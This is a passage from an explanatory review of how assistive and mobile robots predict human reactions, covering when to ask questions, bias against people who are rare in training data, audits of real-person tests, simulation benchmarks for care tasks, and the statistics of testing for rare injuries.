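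An earlier system that never asked questions succeeded on 50% of 20 ambiguous instructions to place a cup in one of two bins. Asking questions raised this to 65%, and learning from corrections raised it to 80%. Each gain is only three trials out of 20. On a harder task, inserting a block, the final success rate over clear and ambiguous instructions was about 73%. The 85% guarantee assumes that the world model's forecasts and the descriptions of them are accurate, which is a large assumption when the outcome depends on how a person reacts.

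People had to intervene during 6% of the cup task, compared with 10% and 16% for two earlier methods. But Yuan and colleagues count a question as a single time step of manual control, although answering takes longer and interrupts the person. For example, if a 100-step task needed five steps of correction and one question, the burden would be 6% by their count, but 15% if the question were as tiresome as ten steps of manual control.

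Whether a robot should ask a question also depends on the stakes. Suppose it doesn't know which side a patient wants to be supported on, and a wrong guess carries a penalty of 10 and a question a penalty of 2. At even odds, guessing has an expected penalty of 5, so the robot should ask. If it is 90% sure, the expected penalty falls to 1, so it should guess. Yuan and colleagues' rule uses only the probabilities, so a robot that was equally unsure about a cup and a painful shoulder would ask about both just as readily. Some people, such as those with dementia, also find questions harder to answer, and no one can reliably say whether their knees are about to give way.

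Robots can also ask people to move. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) describes an earlier system that cleared its path with speech, movement and light touch, and reports that the system solved freezing and improved people's impressions of the robot. These requests also affect people, so the world model should predict their effects too.

The same is true of waiting. Trautman and colleagues noticed that diners found a stopped robot hard to understand, because it might be switched off or waiting for them. Their robot kept turning on the spot to look for a way through, and one diner moved with it, staying in front each time it turned. That was harmless, but stopping can be dangerous when a robot is physically helping someone. Mootz and colleagues' backup action is to brake, which is safe for a ball in a maze. A robot that stops halfway through lifting a patient leaves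 them half standing, so it needs to predict the effects of stopping as well as of continuing.

### Who gets worse service from a cautious robot

A robot that penalises uncertainty can give less help to people who are rare in its training data. Suppose it assigns a value of 1 to helping someone stand and 0.6 to leaving the task to somebody else, then subtracts its uncertainty from the value of helping. For a typical patient with an uncertainty of 0.1, helping scores 0.9 and the robot helps. For a patient with an unusual gait and an uncertainty of 0.5, helping scores 0.5 and the robot declines, even though the patient would benefit just as much. A filter that treats unfamiliar predictions as failures has the same effect, but more abruptly.

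Better calibration doesn't remove the inequality. If an accurate margin is 0.20 metres for a steady walker and 0.89 metres for someone on crutches, the robot will pass the first person in the corridor but block the second person's way. Using the smaller margin for both would serve them equally but put the person on crutches at greater risk. And if the robot keeps declining to help the patient with the unusual gait, it collects no data about them, so its uncertainty about them never falls.

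Cautious exploration, with the patient's consent, could break this cycle. The robot could begin with slow, partial lifts that it can easily reverse, while a physiotherapist stands ready to take over. The patient would know which movements the robot was going to try and could stop at any time. Nine lifts would provide enough of the patient's own data for a 90% prediction set, as long as later lifts resembled those nine. A 99% set would require 99 lifts. A patient who tires by evening might need separate data for mornings and evenings. The robot should move on to faster or fuller lifts only when its forecasts for the slower ones have been accurate.

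Consent is a real choice only if a patient who refuses still gets help from a human carer. Even patients who agree would have to spend hours making the robot useful to them, whereas a typical patient could use it on the first day.

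## Have these predictions been tested on real people?

Researchers have rarely put them to the most direct test. Jiang and Wang audited 113 works from 1999 to 2026, mostly on systems that model another person or agent. They call a test of a forecast direct if one experiment meets three conditions:

1. The system or the experimenter chose the action.
2. A real person responded to it.
3. The model used the proposed action to forecast the response, and the researchers scored that forecast against what the person did.

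The forecast can use only what the system knew when it chose the action, and the model can't have trained on the responses that it forecasts. Seven works had no evaluation that Jiang and Wang could classify. They sorted the other 106 by their main evaluation:

| What the evaluation tested | Equivalent for the corridor robot | Works |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Did the robot get to the end of the corridor? | 40 |
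| Prediction from recorded actions | What did people do next in old logs? | 32 |
| Inference of a current state | Has this person noticed the robot? | 25 |
| A real person's response to an assigned action | Did people step aside when researchers made the robot continue straight? | 9 |

Only two of the last nine studies, Soh and colleagues' study of trust in robots and one of a tutoring game, scored a forecast that met the third condition. Five more offered partial evidence. One predicted people's trust in a robot from the outcome of its task, which the robot wouldn't know before acting. The remaining two measured responses without scoring a forecast. Jiang and Wang also checked every experiment in the 25 works on language models and found no direct test.

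These counts describe a sample that Jiang and Wang chose for relevance, so they don't show how common direct tests are in robotics. The earlier searches missed both direct tests and eight of the nine assigned-action studies. A late search aimed at studies likely to qualify found them, and others may still be missing. Jiang and Wang also broadened their written inclusion rule after assembling the sample, to fit works already in it, but leaving those works out doesn't change the count of two direct tests. One author, who knew the hypothesis, reviewed all the classifications. A second author regraded the decisive cases without seeing the first author's grades and identified the same two studies.

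Tests of physical effects have gone a little further than the audit, which covered social responses. Sun and colleagues tested their dressing model's force predictions on people who weren't in its training data. But those people held their arms still, so this was more a test of how well the model predicts the behavior of sleeves than of people.

Some studies come close to testing these predictions directly. In *Visual Proactivity* (Bo, Bejarano and colleagues, 2026), 30 people each walked towards a real robot 12 times to hand it an object, four times under each of three robot behaviours. In one behaviour, the robot moved so as to suggest a different meeting point. The robot could forecast a person's path 2.5 seconds ahead, but the study's hypotheses were about whether people could tell the behaviours apart and which they preferred. A direct test would have required giving the forecaster the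 robot's planned movement and scoring its forecasts.

### When better forecasts lead to worse choices

The tutoring study also gives a reason not to rely on forecast scores alone. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014) tried to order the lessons in a fractions game so that children would keep playing. Their model assumed that each child was in one of several hidden states. As they raised the number of states from 5 to 20, the model assigned higher probability to the behaviour of children it hadn't trained on. But the estimated reward of the resulting policy peaked at 10 states and then fell.

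A model's likelihood score depends on how well it predicts every detail, including those that don't matter for the decision. Mandel and colleagues give the example of a tea-making robot that models the exact temperature of lukewarm water, when it only needs to model whether the kettle has boiled. Similarly, a model of pedestrians could score higher by predicting the swing of their arms better, even if it got worse at predicting who will step aside.

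Mandel and colleagues estimated the falling reward from logs rather than measuring it with live players. The logs came from a game that chose lessons at random. To evaluate a new policy, they used the parts of the logs where the game chose the same lessons as the policy would have, weighted by how likely the match was. They then tested the policies with the best estimates on 2,000 real students, and the reward was 32% higher than with random or expert-designed lesson orders. This is good evidence for choosing policies by estimated reward, but it doesn't confirm that the 20-state policy would have done badly.

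### Simulated crowds and recorded people

Many tests of robots in crowds use simulated pedestrians that follow ORCA, the collision-avoidance rules used in Huang and colleagues' experiments. An ORCA pedestrian with the same goal and surroundings always makes the same move, so variation in the data comes almost entirely from where the pedestrians start and where they are going, rather than from differences in how they react. A model could be perfectly calibrated on these pedestrians and still have prediction sets that are much too narrow for a real corridor. ORCA pedestrians never fail to notice the robot, stop to film it or step in front of it to test whether it will brake. Programmers can add such behaviour, but they have to guess how often it happens, and the model then learns their guess as if it were aleatoric uncertainty.

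Recordings of people walking among other people capture real hesitation and mistakes. However, the recorded people were responding to another person, and they can't respond to the robot during a replay. Suppose a recorded pedestrian stepped left because someone was walking straight at them. If a simulated robot replaces that person and veers away, the pedestrian still steps left. A planner trained on the replay would predict that people step aside even when the robot has already made room.

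### Simulated bodies

For physical care, researchers often start with a simulated patient. *Assistive Gym* (2019) introduced a widely used set of simulated care tasks in which robots could make mistakes without hurting anyone. In *Assistive VR Gym* (2020), Erickson, Gu and Kemp let eight people take the simulated patient's place using a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers. Two robots tried to feed them, give them a drink, scratch an itch and wash an arm. One robot's average success fell from 46% with simulated patients to 16% with real people, and it sometimes moved its arm behind the wheelchair instead of towards the itch. The other robot's average hardly changed, but it failed every attempt at washing.

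The simulated patients had fixed heights and didn't bend at the waist. After the researchers varied the patients' height and waist bend and retrained the robots, the first robot's success with real people rose to 37%. The old and new policies scored about the same in simulation, so a simulated test would not have shown which was better. Both robots still failed at washing by the study's criterion. The participants were able-bodied, cooperative and aged 19 to 24, and a headset can't reproduce the pressure of a washcloth.

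*A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care*, from September 2026, has a more realistic simulated body for robots to wash. Soft tissue covers a jointed skeleton, so a push dents the forearm and can also move the arm. The researchers set the tissue's stiffness by pushing a robot arm against a medical manikin and matching the simulated dents to the measured ones. A robot has to touch, push or scrub the forearm, upper arm or abdomen using only camera images and readings from its own body. The scores cover task success, peak force, how steady the force is, how close the patient's joints come to their limits and how often the robot stops and starts.

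The safety limits are 35% of the force at which each body region begins to hurt, based on *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022). That gives 35 newtons for the arm and 21 for the abdomen. A controller in which a language model picked from scripted movements completed 102 of 140 trials (72.9%), but only 79 (56.4%) without exceeding a limit. VoxPoser, a planner that turns instructions into a map of where to move, stayed within the limits in every trial it completed, but it completed only 27.9% because it often pressed too lightly to scrub or push. The first controller's safe success rate depends heavily on the chosen limits and would range from 35.0% with limits at 20% of the pain threshold to 71.4% with limits at 70%.

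The benchmark's patient moves only when something pushes it. It can't flinch, tense up, grab the robot's arm or ask the robot to stop, and neither can the manikin used for calibration. The patient's upper arm uses the same settings as the forearm. The benchmark is useful for testing what a robot does to a passive body, and it could also supply true forces for scoring a force model's forecasts, but it can't test forecasts of how a patient reacts.

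Researchers can now also generate care scenarios automatically. The system in Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPHRI*, starts from an instruction such as "scratch a person's right forearm" and produces a furnished room, a person in a suitable pose and a robot movement. AI models propose each part and other AI models criticise it. The researchers generated 50 scenarios, trained policies on two of them and tried those policies on 12 people aged 18 to 35. The figures are the average share of target spots that the robot reached:

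| Task | Simulated people | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Washing the back and legs | 86% | 80% |
| Scratching a still forearm | 92% | 79% |
| Scratching a forearm that moves once | 92% | 63% |

In simulation a spot counted if the tool came within 2 centimetres, while real trials required contact or removal of a marker, so this difference in scoring may explain part of each gap. It can't explain why movement made no difference in simulation but lowered scores by 16 points with real people. The simulated arms moved by 2 to 3 centimetres, whereas participants chose how far to move theirs. Wang and colleagues didn't include moving people in training, and simulating soft bodies was too computationally demanding. Generating more scenarios adds variety in rooms, poses and body shapes, but people's reactions vary only if the simulator models them.

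### A test for the corridor robot

Jiang and Wang propose a direct test for a negotiation assistant that makes one move and predicts one reply. The test adapts well to a robot that meets someone head-on in a corridor and can continue straight or veer.

Researchers would specify both actions exactly, including details such as the robot's speed and the distance at which it begins to veer. They would also define the response, such as whether the person moves at least 30 centimetres sideways within two seconds. Each participant would meet the robot only once, because memory of the first meeting could affect their response in a second. Participants would know beforehand that the robot might take either action.

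Three models would make forecasts. The full model would use the person's movements so far and the robot's action, while Jiang and Wang's history-only and action-only baselines would each use just one of those inputs. The researchers would train all three on data from other people, then freeze them. In each encounter, a computer would log the forecasts for both actions, then assign one to the robot by a virtual coin toss. If a safety operator stopped the robot, the researchers would still count the encounter under the assigned action.

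The researchers would then compare Brier scores. Suppose half the participants are watching where they're going and half are looking at a phone. When the robot continues straight, 95% of the first group and 45% of the second step aside. When it veers, 15% and 5% do. (These invented figures keep the averages of 70% and 10% from the earlier example.) If every model gives the best forecasts that its inputs allow, the expected scores are:

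| Model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| History only | 0.218 |
| Action only | 0.150 |
| History and action | 0.118 |

To pass, the full model has to beat both baselines, with a 95% confidence interval for each improvement that lies entirely above zero. For an 80% chance of passing each comparison, the researchers would need about 35 participants for the history-only baseline and about 150 for the action-only one. These estimates assume a perfect model, so a real one would need more participants. The numbers are still modest because each participant's response scores all the models. By contrast, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates that distinguishing two robots with success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials of each.

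Missing data could make the result unreliable. If the robot blocks the camera's view in 10 of 150 encounters, the researchers won't know whether those people stepped aside. Jiang and Wang recommend calculating the improvement with the missing outcomes that would be worst for the model, and again with those that would be best. If all ten people were watching the robot as it continued straight, the worst case would reduce the improvement over the action-only baseline from 0.032 to 0.003.

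Jiang and Wang's protocol tests probabilities but not prediction sets, so the corridor version needs a further check. Before the coin toss, the model would also record a prediction set for each action, a region meant to contain the person's position two seconds later 90% of the time. The researchers would count misses separately for the two actions. Otherwise, 99% coverage when the robot veers and 81% when it continues straight would average to 90%, hiding the failure in the more dangerous case. With about 75 people per action, the check would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a drop in coverage to 80%. Detecting a drop to 85% would take about 250 people per action.

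The same data could address the problem that Mandel and colleagues found. Let $\pi(h_i)$ be the action that a policy would choose for participant $i$, $a_i$ the action from the coin toss, and $r_i$ a reward for progress minus a penalty for coming too close. An unbiased estimate of the policy's average reward is

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbb{1}[a_i=\pi(h_i)]}{0.5}\,r_i,$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the two actions match and 0 otherwise. About half the participants count, each with double weight. Developers could then check whether the model with the better forecasts also chooses better actions.

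The experiment covers one response in one corridor. It wouldn't show how the same people behave in their tenth encounter with the robot, or how people respond to actions other than the two tested.

### How many encounters does a rare injury need?

A few hundred participants can reveal common reactions, but they are far too few for rare injuries. If the chance of injury is $p$ in each independent encounter, the chance of $n$ encounters without one is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

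$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. At 95% confidence, the true injury rate could still be as high as 13.9% after 20 encounters without injury. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such encounters. If one injury occurs, the total rises to about 4,700.

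A robot with 200 encounters a day would complete 3,000 in 15 days. But a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean an injury every five days, which is too often. To show the robot injures fewer than one person a year, its developers would need about 219,000 encounters without injury, or three years of operation. A software update during that time could change the robot's behaviour enough to make the earlier encounters poor evidence of its safety.

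The encounters also have to be independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share equipment or operators, and encounters that involve the same people may be correlated too. If 3,000 encounters involve only 20 office workers, all steady on their feet, they provide almost no evidence about people who are unsteady. A type of person who makes up 13.9% of the population could be missing from a group of 20.

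Testing whether a predicted probability of rare harm is accurate takes even more data than showing that the harm is rare. If a model predicts a 0.1% chance of injury per encounter and the true chance is 0.2%, researchers would need about 9,000 encounters for an 80% chance of detecting the error. About 18 people would be injured in those encounters.

### Learning about harm without causing it

Researchers can't randomly choose whether a robot lets a patient fall, so they have to rely on indirect evidence to test a model's predictions about dangerous actions.

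Near misses are one source of data for testing these predictions. If a person comes within 20 centimetres of the moving robot in 5% of encounters, then 3,000 encounters contain about 150 near misses, enough to estimate the rate to within 0.8 percentage points and to score forecasts of it. The injury rate is the near-miss rate multiplied by the chance that a near miss causes injury, plus the rate of injuries without a near miss, which could happen when somebody trips while backing up from a robot two metres away. The chance that a near miss causes injury can change with the robot's behaviour. If a new policy halves the number of near misses but makes each one three times as likely to injure someone, the robot looks safer while injuries from near misses rise by half.

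Low-force trials give information about contact itself. Behrens and colleagues pressed or struck 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body, raising the load until it became slightly painful. In the pressing trials, volunteers held a switch that made the device recoil at once. For impacts, the researchers raised a pendulum's speed in steps of 0.05 metres per second, or 0.01 on the head. They tested the arms and legs first, and confirmed that pain there came at much lower forces than injury before moving to less resistant places. Doctors ruled out the neck muscle because a blow there could affect vital nerves.

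Such trials assume that pain comes before injury, and *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) states this explicitly. The assumption is reasonable for most healthy adults but poor for a patient with fragile skin or little feeling in their legs. That study tested 90 men, and *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) tested 40 healthy men, but Behrens and colleagues found that men's and women's thresholds differ in some parts of the body. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a trial with 37 people, reports that results vary considerably between studies because the contact conditions differ.

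These trials also leave out how people react. Behrens and colleagues strapped the body part in place and gave volunteers sleep masks and headphones so that they wouldn't tense up before the load arrived. This made the pain measurement cleaner, but a patient who sees a robot's arm coming may well tense, twist away or lose their balance. A robot can use the results to decide which predicted forces to avoid, but not to predict what the person will do on contact.

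Staged deployment tests real reactions while limiting how many people a mistake can hurt. A robot might start at 0.35 metres per second, the limit in Bo and colleagues' study, with an operator ready to stop it, and speed up only after a set number of encounters. If the risk of injury at a new speed were 1% per encounter, there would be a 95% chance of at least one injury within 300 encounters, so the developers would probably discover the danger before thousands of people had met the robot. Staging would not prevent that first injury, which is a good reason to begin with manikins and informed volunteers.

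Each stage provides evidence mainly about its own speed, since people may react differently to a faster robot. Developers can check whether the model's forecasts hold at higher speeds by recording its forecasts for the next speed before trying it. If a model has correctly predicted people's reactions to two increases in speed, its forecasts for a third deserve more trust than those of a model tested only at the speed of its training data. Developers can't test actions that they expect to injure someone, but a rough forecast is enough for those actions because the robot should avoid them whether the risk of injury is 5% or 50%. Forecasts of low risk need the most testing, since the robot will act on them.
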